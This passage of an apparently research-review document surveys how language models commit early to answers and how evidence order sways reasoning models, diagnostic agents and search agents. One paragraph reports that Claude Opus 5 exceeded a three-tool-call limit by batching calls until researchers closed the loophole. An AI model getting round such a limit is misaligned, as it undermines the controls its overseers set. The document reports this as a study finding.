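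*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) measured the effect of a model's first concrete attempt on problems that have several solutions. It cut each reasoning trace at successive points, let the model continue from each, and counted how often the new ending gave the same solution as the original trace. Around the point where the model first tried a solution, this share rose by 11 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, 18 in OLMo and 44 in Qwen3-1.7B. Trying a solution makes a model more likely to give it as the final answer, but the share usually reached 90% only after 40–80% of the reasoning. When several solutions are equally good, it is sensible to keep the first one that works.

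Clearer cases of harm come from a model that reads images. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly after reasoning. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option took the lead by the middle of the trace and never lost it. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, with a probability of 0.285 against 0.268, but after a quarter of the trace the wrong option led 0.285 to 0.266.

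Pan and colleagues then swapped the image for a blank, blurred or unrelated one while keeping the text the same. By the end of the trace, the real image raised the probability of the correct option by 0.074 and that of the wrong one by only 0.015. The image still supported the correct option, but the model's own text outweighed it. This looks like a priority error that the model created while reasoning, although the averages are small and cover only cases that ended in a wrong answer.

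### Hypothesis lock-in

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose *hypothesis lock-in*, a mechanism by which a first guess could make a model overconfident. In their account, the model forms an initial hypothesis from the question, and the text it writes next depends on that hypothesis. The model is more likely to write text that supports the hypothesis than text that contradicts it, so support accumulates. Its stated confidence depends on how consistent the trace is, so confidence rises as the trace gets longer, while accuracy depends only on whether the initial hypothesis was right. For example, if 60% of initial hypotheses are right and longer reasoning raises average confidence from 70% to 95% without changing any answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 to 35 points.

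If the account is right, calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, should rise again once reasoning becomes long. Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with limits of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 reasoning tokens. Some confident wrong answers given without reasoning persisted after short reasoning, but calibration error fell from 0.104 at 128 tokens to 0.050 at 512 and 0.015 at 2,048.

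Hiremath and Hiremath also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every limit. Calibration error, as they define it, can't be smaller than that excess, so this result and their reported calibration errors can't both be right. They call the results illustrative and acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through a trace.

Other models often abandon an early interpretation as they reason further, which is the opposite of lock-in. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examined whether reasoning models take "some" to mean "some but not all" or in its literal sense, which allows "all". EXAONE-Deep accepted the "not all" reading in 61.5% of cases after 128 tokens of reasoning but in only 17.9% at the end. Nemotron-Nano-9B's rate fell from 64.1% to 11.5%.

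The inserted correction in Zhou and colleagues' experiment didn't commit the model to an error either, whereas the altered first step in Liao and colleagues' experiment often did. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues' 1.5B model had already written enough to reach the right answer and could return to that reasoning, while in Liao and colleagues' experiment the wrong number was in the first step of the trace. The experiments also used different problems and wording, so testing this explanation would require placing the same wrong statement at different points in the same trace. Another approach is the Martingale Score, which checks whether a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next revision.

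### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If a model has already chosen its answer when the trace begins, a linear probe of its internal activations should be able to recover that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained such probes on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four yes-or-no tasks and read the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe did worse on tasks where reasoning helped more:

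| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether sports statements are plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On logical deduction, the other four models' probes scored only 0.69 to 0.78. So these models often have an answer in advance on tasks that don't require reasoning, but much less reliably on tasks that do.

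A model that has an answer before it reasons can still change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model, even though the models could answer these questions without a reasoning trace.

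In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 on two benchmarks in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, both trained to reason at length. The early probe reading matched the reading at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time. This is strong evidence of an early leaning, though a sizeable minority of decisions could still change during the reasoning.

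Both groups also used *steering*, which means adding the direction the probe found to the model's activations, to test whether the signal influences behaviour. At the strongest setting, Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed between 11% and 79% of tool decisions when the models reasoned, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, a steered model supported the wrong answer by claiming that Lionel Messi was a basketball player.

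These cases show that a model can write reasons for a choice that something else produced. They don't quite show that a choice made before the trace controls the answer, because both groups kept adding the direction while the model wrote. A cleaner test would change the activations only before the first reasoning token.

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point after which further reasoning no longer matters. They cut traces after every sentence and recorded the forced answer and its probability. Their *commitment boundary* is the sentence that brings the largest jump in that probability. This differs from the commitment point defined above, though the two should be close when a model settles suddenly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6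 times the second largest.

Three models were tested on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before that point, many traces contained confident guesses that the model later revised. Afterward, the traces often still included doubts and checks, but the answer barely changed.

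To test the two parts separately, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% after it. Changing half of the numbers lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

The comparison isn't quite even. Damaging the early part also meant removing everything after it, so no later check could repair the damage. When the later part was damaged, the model could still read the intact early part. The experiment therefore shows that later text adds little when the earlier reasoning is sound, but not that it would fail to correct an earlier mistake. The later text did have some influence, since damaging half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

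*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) measures more simply how much the later text contributes, by cutting reasoning traces short. Models kept over 90% of their correct answers when given only the first three quarters of each trace, about 75% when given the first half, and nearly 50% when given the first quarter. Much of the text was redundant on average, but about one in four correct answers still depended on the second half.

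### Difficulty and the conflicting results

One study found almost no early answers at all. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 200 school arithmetic problems and asked for the answer after each step. Accuracy was 1.5% before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. Only 3.5% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step. The figure for Qwen 2.5-7B was 4.1%. (Garcia also warns that an explicit answer line in a finished solution can distort tests that corrupt its steps.)

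This is consistent with the evidence that first steps matter. Deciding to divide when the problem requires multiplication can ruin a solution before the model has calculated anything. The studies also use different definitions of a step. Liao and colleagues started a new step at words that signal a change of direction, so their first step could contain a whole attempt at the problem, while Garcia's was one step in a short solution. Garcia's measure also counts only correct answers, so it would miss a model that had settled early on a wrong answer.

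Task difficulty explains more of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At successive points in each trace, they predicted the final answer using a probe, a forced answer, and another model that read the trace so far. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, well before the other model could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

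Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could recover final answers to MMLU-Redux questions earlier in the trace for larger models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits Garcia's result that the two small Qwen models could almost never solve arithmetic problems without written steps, though a large model can answer the same problems at once. It also fits the low probe scores Cox and colleagues found for logical deduction.

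Difficulty doesn't fully explain the boundary's position. Scalena and colleagues found that it depended more on the model family than on the task, as the gap between Gemma and gpt-oss-20b suggests. But they excluded traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removed the easiest questions, where commitment should come earliest, and probably made difficulty look less important than it is.

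### When settling early does harm

When a model already knows the answer, as with the capital of France, committing early in its trace is a sign of competence. Boppana and colleagues stopped traces once their probe predicted the answer with high confidence, which cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. An early commitment point therefore isn't evidence of a fault. To establish harm, a researcher has to show that the model would have done better without its early text or if it had committed later.

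Zhou and colleagues compared stopping with continuing at 379 places where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct answer, sampling four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but at 348 of the 379 places, all four continuations kept the correct answer. Even a rule that used the correct answers to stop every trace at its best moment would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points in this model and 2.5 in the 7B version.

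So sticking with a right answer helps a little. But accuracy on traces unfinished after 2,048 tokens rose by 8.5 points over the next 2,048 in the smaller model and by 20.0 in the larger one. Forcing an early answer in every trace would have lost those gains. An average over all questions can hide this loss, because the easy questions that the model settles correctly outnumber the hard ones that need more time.

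The harm from early commitment should appear at points where the model's current answer is wrong. A researcher could sample continuations from there and compare them with fresh attempts at the same question, allowing both the same number of further tokens. Both have the same evidence, but only the continuations contain the model's earlier text. If fresh attempts succeed 60% of the time and continuations 20%, the earlier text has lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points. If both succeed 20% of the time, the question is hard and the early answer did no damage. Liao and colleagues' experiment with altered first steps comes closest to this test, but it used text the researchers had edited rather than the model's own mistakes.

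In all these tasks, the model has the whole question before it starts to reason, so if it settles on an answer early, it can at worst fail to use evidence it has already read. A doctor often makes a first diagnosis before the test results arrive, and a model that commits at that stage may then give the results too little weight.

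## Evidence that arrives in stages or has to be searched for

Suppose an agent investigating the well reports "contaminated" as soon as the probability of contamination rises above 0.75, and "safe" as soon as it falls below 0.25. If the two neighbours' complaints come first, the probability reaches 0.80 after the second, and the agent reports contamination without seeing the laboratory result. If the laboratory result comes first, the probability drops to 0.09, and the agent reports that the well is safe. The order of the evidence reverses the conclusion even though the agent applies Bayes' theorem correctly to every item it reads.

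In *order-dependent stopping*, an agent stops before reading all the evidence, so the order determines which items it sees. This is compatible with order invariance, because the agent reaches its different conclusions from different evidence. In *order-dependent weighting*, a system reads all the same items in both orders and still reaches different conclusions, which avoiding a delay cannot justify. Whether early stopping is a mistake depends on how burdensome it is to wait for more evidence. An agent that stops at a probability of 0.80 accepts a one-in-five chance of being wrong. That may be reasonable if a laboratory test takes three weeks, but it is careless if the result is in the next unread email.

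Early evidence has even more influence when the system chooses what to read. After reading two complaints about well water, an agent may search for "causes of well contamination" and find pages written on the assumption that the water is contaminated. It should have asked whether anyone had tested the water.

### Diagnosing from one finding at a time

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested when models stop waiting for more evidence. Their benchmark, MedEVM, has 1,050 published medical cases, each with ten candidate diagnoses. The model receives the findings one at a time, about 26 per case, and after each one it either waits for the next or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case.

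The *sufficiency boundary* is the first finding at which the evidence so far rules out all nine wrong candidates. Three language models from different companies marked it independently, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases where all three chose the same finding. On average, the boundary was the 21st finding. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases, and their own placements typically varied by about one finding.

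Feng and colleagues tested nine Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, and none timed its answers well. Qwen3-8B submitted before the boundary in 99.1% of cases. Kimi-K2.5 did so in only 15.8%, but it and the two other most cautious models gave no answer in roughly a third of cases.

Depending on the model, between 10.4% and 47.1% of the diagnoses made before the boundary were correct, while a random guess among ten candidates would be right 10% of the time. A doctor may reasonably act early on a diagnosis that is 95% likely, but these were much less reliable, and there was no penalty for waiting in this test.

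Lack of medical knowledge explains only part of this. Feng and colleagues took the cases each model had answered early and wrongly, and gave that model the evidence up to the boundary in a fresh context. The models then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49–78% of those cases.

Turning on thinking mode made the timing worse. Seven models then submitted before the boundary in 94.1–99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early submission rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and the accuracy of its submitted diagnoses fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The rates stayed above 85% when Feng and colleagues allowed a margin of two findings, so uncertainty about the exact boundary can't explain them. But six of the seven models are from the Qwen family and all seven had the same prompt, so the result may not hold for reasoning models in general.

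### Separating stopping from weighting

Feng and colleagues then shuffled the findings that came before the boundary and left the rest in place, so any model that waited until the boundary had received the same evidence in both orders. The researchers counted an outcome as changed if the model submitted a different diagnosis, or if it answered in one order but never answered in the other.

Reordering changed 29.0–52.9% of outcomes. Many of these pairs include a run in which the model stopped early, so it may have based its two answers on different findings. Among the pairs that reached the boundary in both orders, the figure was 3.6–20.6%. (The lowest value comes from Qwen3-8B, which got that far in both orders in only seven cases.)

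In the pairs that reached the boundary, the probabilities a model gave to the ten diagnoses were also very similar in the two orders. Feng and colleagues measured the difference with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and, in their units, about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The averages were between 0.009 and 0.044. Outcomes could still differ because a model close to its threshold for answering may submit in one order and wait in the other. MedEVM therefore gives strong evidence that order affects when models stop, but much weaker evidence that it affects how they weight findings. However, the pairs that reached the boundary were selected for the model's caution, and its weighting might be worse in the cases it answered early.

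Some of the 29.0–52.9% of outcomes that changed are also due to chance rather than the order of the findings, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The main results don't include the obvious baseline of how often two runs in the same order disagree. In a related control, Feng and colleagues changed only the letters attached to the diagnoses, and 9.7–28.8% of outcomes changed, which suggests that the models are fairly unstable.

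### False leads before and after the decisive finding

Feng and colleagues also added misleading findings to 318 cases. Each finding favoured a particular wrong diagnosis and had a weak and a strong version, matched for type and format. For example, one patient had a ball of fungus in the middle ear. The decisive finding was a tissue sample containing fungal threads, and the strong misleading finding was a pressure test suggesting ordinary fluid behind the eardrum.

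When the lead came early, the strong version raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by 11.1–24.6 percentage points more than the weak one. This is correct behaviour, since stronger evidence should have more effect, but the strong version also lowered final accuracy by 1.0–26.7 points.

The loss in accuracy seems to come largely from the model stopping too early. Qwen3.8-27B was 25.1 points less accurate with a strong lead than with a weak one. But when Feng and colleagues made it read the whole case before they measured its belief, the strong lead left the wrong diagnosis only 6.1 points more probable. The model could mostly recover from the lead by reading the rest of the case, but it often submitted the wrong diagnosis before doing so.

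Even a Bayesian might keep a difference of that size. If a weak lead followed by the decisive finding leaves odds of 1 to 50 on the wrong diagnosis, a strong lead with five times the likelihood ratio, followed by the same finding, leaves odds of 1 to 10. The probabilities are about 2% and 9%.

The models' response to a lead that arrived just after the boundary is harder to defend. In that position, the strong version of the lead reduced the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis ranked first by 3.9–17.9 percentage points more than the weak version did. If the boundary was right, the models already had enough evidence to exclude the wrong diagnosis, and they made a priority error by letting a weaker, later finding override that evidence.

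### Choosing which fact to ask for

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) let a model request one fact at a time, whereas the models in MedEVM could not choose their next finding. It used 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the complete file. The model was GPT-5.5 according to the paper's main text, but DeepSeek V3.2 according to its appendix. For comparison, the same model also picked the most useful facts from each complete case without being told the diagnosis.

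After three requests, the model was right in 33.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% when it had the first three facts picked in hindsight. Some requests returned nothing new, so three requests produced an average of 2.09 facts. But when Ling gave the model the same number of facts in both conditions, the gap was still large (33.1% against 63.0%). The model mainly struggled to ask for the right things. In 64.6% of cases, six requests did not turn up the fact it had ranked first in hindsight.

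Hindsight is an unfairly high standard, because nobody knows in advance which test will come back positive, and a sensible doctor may order three that find nothing. The missing facts still mattered. In a subset of 33 cases, adding the top-ranked missing fact corrected wrong diagnoses more often than adding another fact from the same case, by 38.8 percentage points.

Ling also reversed the order of the hindsight facts in 100 cases, and accuracy fell from 70.3% to 44.3%. These figures are averages over six stages. At each stage a fresh copy of the model gave a diagnosis, first from one fact, then from two, and so on up to six. The drop is not good evidence of a huge order effect, because the model had the best facts at nearly every stage when they came first but only near the end when they came last.

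Suppose one fact settles the diagnosis and the other five are useless. A perfect reasoner would be right at all six stages if that fact came first, but only at the sixth if it came last. Its average accuracy across stages would fall from 100% to 17%, even though its final answer was the same. Only a difference at the sixth stage, where both orders contain all six facts, would be an order effect. The drop from 70.3% to 44.3% still shows how much accuracy an agent loses if it has to act before the useful evidence arrives.

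### The first search result

An agent that searches the web doesn't control the order of the results, and it rarely reads them all. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied how the first result affects the agent's answer. They generated 1,000 small collections of fictional documents, so that no model could know the facts beforehand. The main order test ran each of ten models on 200 of these collections.

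A typical question was who directed an invented symposium in 2003. Three documents in the collection gave the right name and two gave a wrong one. The first page of search results always showed one document for each name and one irrelevant document, and only the positions of the two competing documents changed. The agent could make three tool calls, each to run a search or open a document. In a separate condition, Xiao and Yu skipped the search and put all five relevant documents in the prompt.

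The table shows how much the share of wrong answers rose when a document with the wrong name came first. The last column gives the share of wrong answers when the wrong document came first but the agent still opened one with the right name.

| Model | Rise when searching (points) | Rise with all evidence supplied (points) | No choice made when searching | Wrong after opening a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
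| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 66% of 181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 69% of 193 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 22% of 159 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 41% of 198 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0% of 58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 12% of 175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 16% of 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 34% of 165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% | 34% of 106 |
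| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 4% of 192 |

Xiao and Yu detected the effect in nine models when the models searched for evidence. For Fable 5, so many responses were missing that the true effect could have gone in either direction. When the models were given all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect. Xiao and Yu did not report how much answers vary between identical runs, but random variation would not consistently favour one order, so it can't account for effects this large.

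Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 went wrong at different points. Opus 5 was never wrong after opening a document with the right name, but it opened none in 142 of 200 trials and was wrong in 43% of those trials. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened one and still gave the wrong name two times out of three. Its overall error rate was about 69% when the wrong document came first and about 3% when that document came second, so it was mostly repeating the first result.

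These rates don't prove that opening the right document would have prevented Opus 5's errors, because Opus 5 chose when to open it, and the trials in which it did may have differed in other ways. The search page also showed the first nine words of each document, so an agent could often learn part of the name without opening anything.

The comparison between searching and having everything supplied is also imperfect, because the balance of evidence could differ. When the prompt contained all five documents, the right name had a majority of three to two. An agent that searched once and opened both competing documents had used up its three calls and had one document for each name, so its evidence was tied if nothing else separated the two. A model that breaks ties in favour of the first result would show a large order effect without misjudging the strength of any document, much like the models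 that picked the first of two equally good résumés. When the evidence is tied, "the sources conflict" is a good answer, and several models gave it in most trials.

This makes the size of the effect hard to compare between models. GLM-5 has the smallest rise in the table partly because it declined to choose in 89% of searches. When the wrong document came first, most of the few answers it gave were wrong. It also declined in about two thirds of the trials that supplied all the evidence, so only about a third of those trials could show an order effect.

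The tight limit on tool calls seems to have contributed to the effect in at least one model. In an earlier version of the test, agents could exceed the three-call limit by sending several calls at once, and Opus 5's effect was only 7 points. It rose to 36 when Xiao and Yu closed this loophole. Most other models changed much less.

### When the user suggests an answer

In another test, Xiao and Yu had the user add a wrong guess to the question, such as "I believe it was this person, but I'm not sure, can you check?" The agent had eight tool calls. The better evidence was recognisable because first-hand records from the time supported the right answer, while only later records supported the wrong one.

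The guess caused no detectable loss of accuracy in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The other six models lost between 15 and 44 percentage points, but for different reasons. In the table, "counter-evidence" means documents that support the right answer, and the arrows show the change from no guess to a wrong guess.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence appeared in results | Agent opened it | Gave the guessed answer after opening it |
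|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 18% |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna put the guessed name into 79% of its queries, up from 14% without a guess, and the keyword-based search tool returned documents containing that name. Luna may have been looking for support for the guess, or it may just have copied the name from the question. Qwen3-Next's search results usually included the counter-evidence, but the model opened it less often than it did without a guess. The last three models read the counter-evidence about as often as they did without a guess, but gave the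 wrong answer more often.

A user's guess is evidence, so a model may reasonably start by checking it. But a hesitant guess is weak evidence compared with a first-hand record, and a model that searches only for the guessed name never weighs one against the other.

Xiao and Yu told models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, and most became more accurate. Sol's accuracy rose by 40 points and Luna's by 30, and both opened counter-evidence much more often. GLM-5's accuracy also rose by 30 points, although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. It had already been reading those documents, so the instruction presumably changed how it used them. MiniMax M2.5 opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. These tests were exploratory, but they show that the number of documents an agent reads is a poor measure of how well it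 weighs them.

An agent's past work can also keep it from finding new evidence. Xiao and Yu gave models a fabricated history of ten search steps that led nowhere, then recorded whether they switched to a more productive line of search. Qwen3-Next always switched when it had no history, 87% of the time after an equally long history of irrelevant searches, and 23.5% of the time after the dead-end history. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead-end history than after the irrelevant one, while MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. Describing the work in the prompt as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that the models were defending their own past choices.

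In a medical consultation, a patient with a mistaken belief may also be the doctor's only source of evidence. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), a language model played patients from 1,273 medical exam questions. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a plausible wrong answer and emphasised whatever supported it, but still mentioned the contrary details. After three rounds of conversation, the model playing the doctor chose one of four answers.

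The biased patients lowered accuracy in all six models. The loss ranged from 7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 39 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell to 25%, no better than guessing. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. When the models erred, they chose the patient's answer 47–81% of the time. An even split among the three wrong answers would give 33%, but that baseline is a little too low because Zuo and colleagues gave the patient the wrong answer most likely to mislead.

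These models are old, and current ones may resist better. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the patient held the same belief from the first message to the last. The losses could come from the early suggestion, the repetition or the slanted account of the symptoms. To isolate the effect of the early suggestion, an experimenter would have to let the patient mention the belief only once, and compare conversations where it comes at the start with ones where it comes at the end.

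### Making a system wait

If early stopping causes the errors, forcing a model to wait should correct many of them. Feng and colleagues tested this by rerunning the cases that each model had answered before the boundary and turning every early diagnosis into a decision to wait. Once the boundary finding arrived, the model could answer or keep waiting.

Delaying the answer raised accuracy by 29.6–48.4 percentage points in the cases that models had answered early. Qwen3-32B had answered 371 cases early and was right in 32.6% of them, compared with 62.3% after the delay. Models lost a correct diagnosis in only 1.9–6.2% of the cases. Accuracy over the whole benchmark rose less for models that seldom answered early, by only 5.3 points for the two Kimi models.

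A deployed system could not use this method as it stands, because the method relies on annotations that mark when the evidence has become sufficient, and these were made with the complete case in view. The procedure also deleted each blocked diagnosis from the conversation, so the gains show how much waiting helps a model that has no record of its earlier attempts to answer. A model that had already told the patient its first diagnosis might be less likely to change it.

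Feng and colleagues also built EVD-Harness, a version that works without the boundary. The model first proposes a diagnosis, using a reference collection on how to tell similar diseases apart. In a separate call, the same model reviews the proposal and must quote the findings that support it. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record. If the review identifies a gap or the quotations fail the check, the system waits for the next finding.

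Accuracy rose in all five models tested, by 12.0 points in Qwen3-32B and 51.1 in Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the gain in Opus 4.8 probably came from getting it to answer, since it left 8.4% of cases unanswered, down from 59.8%. Reordering the findings changed the diagnosis in 28.5–44.5% of cases without the harness and 0.9–4.5% with it. That fits the view that stopping caused most of the earlier disagreement, although the reference collection and the review could also have made the models' judgments more consistent.

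In a trial on 200 cases, removing the reference collection lowered accuracy by 9.0–14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered it by 3.5–9.0 points. So a good part of the improvement came from extra medical knowledge. The quotation check can catch an invented finding, but it will pass a real one that barely supports the diagnosis.

Zuo and colleagues tried a different remedy, in which one model talks to the patient and another, o1-mini, reads the transcript and decides. With biased patients, this raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models and lowered it by 1 point for GPT-4o. The best prompt instruction, to consider all relevant medical aspects, added only 2.5 to 5.5 points.

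The comparison mainly shows the benefit of a stronger judge rather than of dividing the labour, because in the baseline the original model also gave its final answer after the conversation, from the complete record. o1-mini did better still when it held the whole consultation itself, at 85.1%, compared with 64–76% when it judged conversations led by other models. The weaker models had probably asked less useful questions and gone along with the patient's theory, and o1-mini could not ask its own questions when it had only the transcript.

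## Why language models are sensitive to order

A language model has to be sensitive to word order, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Order effects arise when this sensitivity extends to things whose order shouldn't matter, such as the three items of evidence about the well. One explanation is that the way models process text makes these effects unavoidable. Others are that models learn them in training and that the effects are a reasonable response to how people write.

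### Processing text from left to right

Most current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* updates every token's internal representation with information from other tokens, in proportions that the model computes. *Causal masking* restricts attention so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If the complaints about the well come before the laboratory result, the model processes the complaints without any information about the result, but it can use the complaints when it processes the result. The final token, from which the model computes its answer, can draw on the whole text.

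Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that causal masking makes primacy, anchoring and order-dependence mathematically inevitable. Their argument starts from *positional privilege*, the total attention that a position receives from itself and all later positions. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, three items of evidence followed by a question, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. In one layer, the first token receives all of its own attention, half of the second's, a third of the third's and a quarter of the fourth's, for a total of 2.08. The second, third and fourth tokens receive totals of 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25.

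The argument has three assumptions:

- Attention is never negative, and at least some of it goes to an earlier token.
- The model uses causal masking.
- The model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

Wu and colleagues derive from the first two assumptions that privilege always falls from one position to the next. They then reverse a text, which moves its opening item from the position with the most privilege to the one with the least. They argue that some reordering must change the output, because if no such reversal ever did, the output would depend only on which tokens the text contained, which would contradict the third assumption.

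The argument is weak because its third assumption already contains the conclusion, and the four-token example shows that the other two are not enough to reach it. In a model with a single layer and no other information about position, the question token gives a quarter of its attention to each item, so it receives the same average in any order. This model has causal masking and unequal privilege but no order effect, so order-dependent processing does not necessarily produce order-dependent answers.

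Even with the third assumption, the theorem implies little about evidence. A model that distinguishes the two sentences about the dog already satisfies it. The theorem also requires only that some probability change, even if just from 0.290 to 0.291. It doesn't specify the direction of the change either, because Wu and colleagues define primacy bias as an absolute difference between two orders, so a strong recency effect would also count.

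The claim that privilege always falls also has a gap, because its proof works only if later tokens give equal attention to both positions being compared. Suppose the second token gives 90% of its attention to itself and 10% to the first, while the third gives 90% to the second and 5% each to the first and itself. The first position then receives 1.15 in total and the second receives 1.80.

In a second theorem, Wu and colleagues claim that an irrelevant number (an anchor) placed before a question must leave some information in the answer. But later steps can cancel or ignore information that enters a representation, so it need not reach the answer. Their formula gives a rough minimum of 3.2 nats (a unit of information) for a typical transformer. In their experiments, each question was paired with one of two anchors, so an answer could carry at most 0.69 nats about which anchor the prompt contained.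 The formula therefore can't give a general minimum.

Their third theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every order. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so exact averaging is impractical, though averaging over a random sample of orders gives a good approximation. The theorem applies only to this method. If the items are independent, a system could instead assess each one separately and add up the log-odds, which takes ten assessments.

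To test their account, Wu and colleagues put an irrelevant number at one of eight positions in a passage and asked 12 models for an estimate. The models were from older generations, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. On average, the number had less influence the later it appeared. This is evidence of primacy in those models, but training could produce the same pattern.

In a parallel study of 289 people, an anchor also had more effect when it came before the background information than when it came after. Wu and colleagues report a standardised difference of 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. However, the averages and standard deviations they give imply a difference of about 0.79, which is above that range.

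### How architecture favours some positions

The single-layer example has no order effect, but adding layers changes that, and real models have dozens. In the second layer, the question token draws on representations that already include information from earlier tokens. Information from the first item can now reach the question token both directly and through every token in between, which gives it more routes than information from the third item.

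*Residual connections* work in the other direction. They add each layer's output to the token's existing representation, so each token keeps some of its own information. The table shows how much each token contributes to the final representation in the four-token example, with attention still divided equally:

| Design | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
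| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, each token keeping half of its own information | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The last row is U-shaped, with the most influence at the two ends. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives this pattern for networks of any depth and found it in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. Removing the model's position encoding (the signal that marks where tokens are) made almost no difference. The U-shape remained after training.

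This is much better evidence for an architectural cause than the impossibility argument is. However, the peak at the end belongs to the final token, which in most prompts is part of the question or the formatting after it. Among the three items of evidence in the table, influence falls with position. The final peak therefore doesn't by itself explain a recency effect on evidence, though Chowdhury reports that training spreads the peak back over earlier tokens. He also says that the bias can be overcome, and that his measure, the sensitivity of the final representation to each input token, does not directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information.

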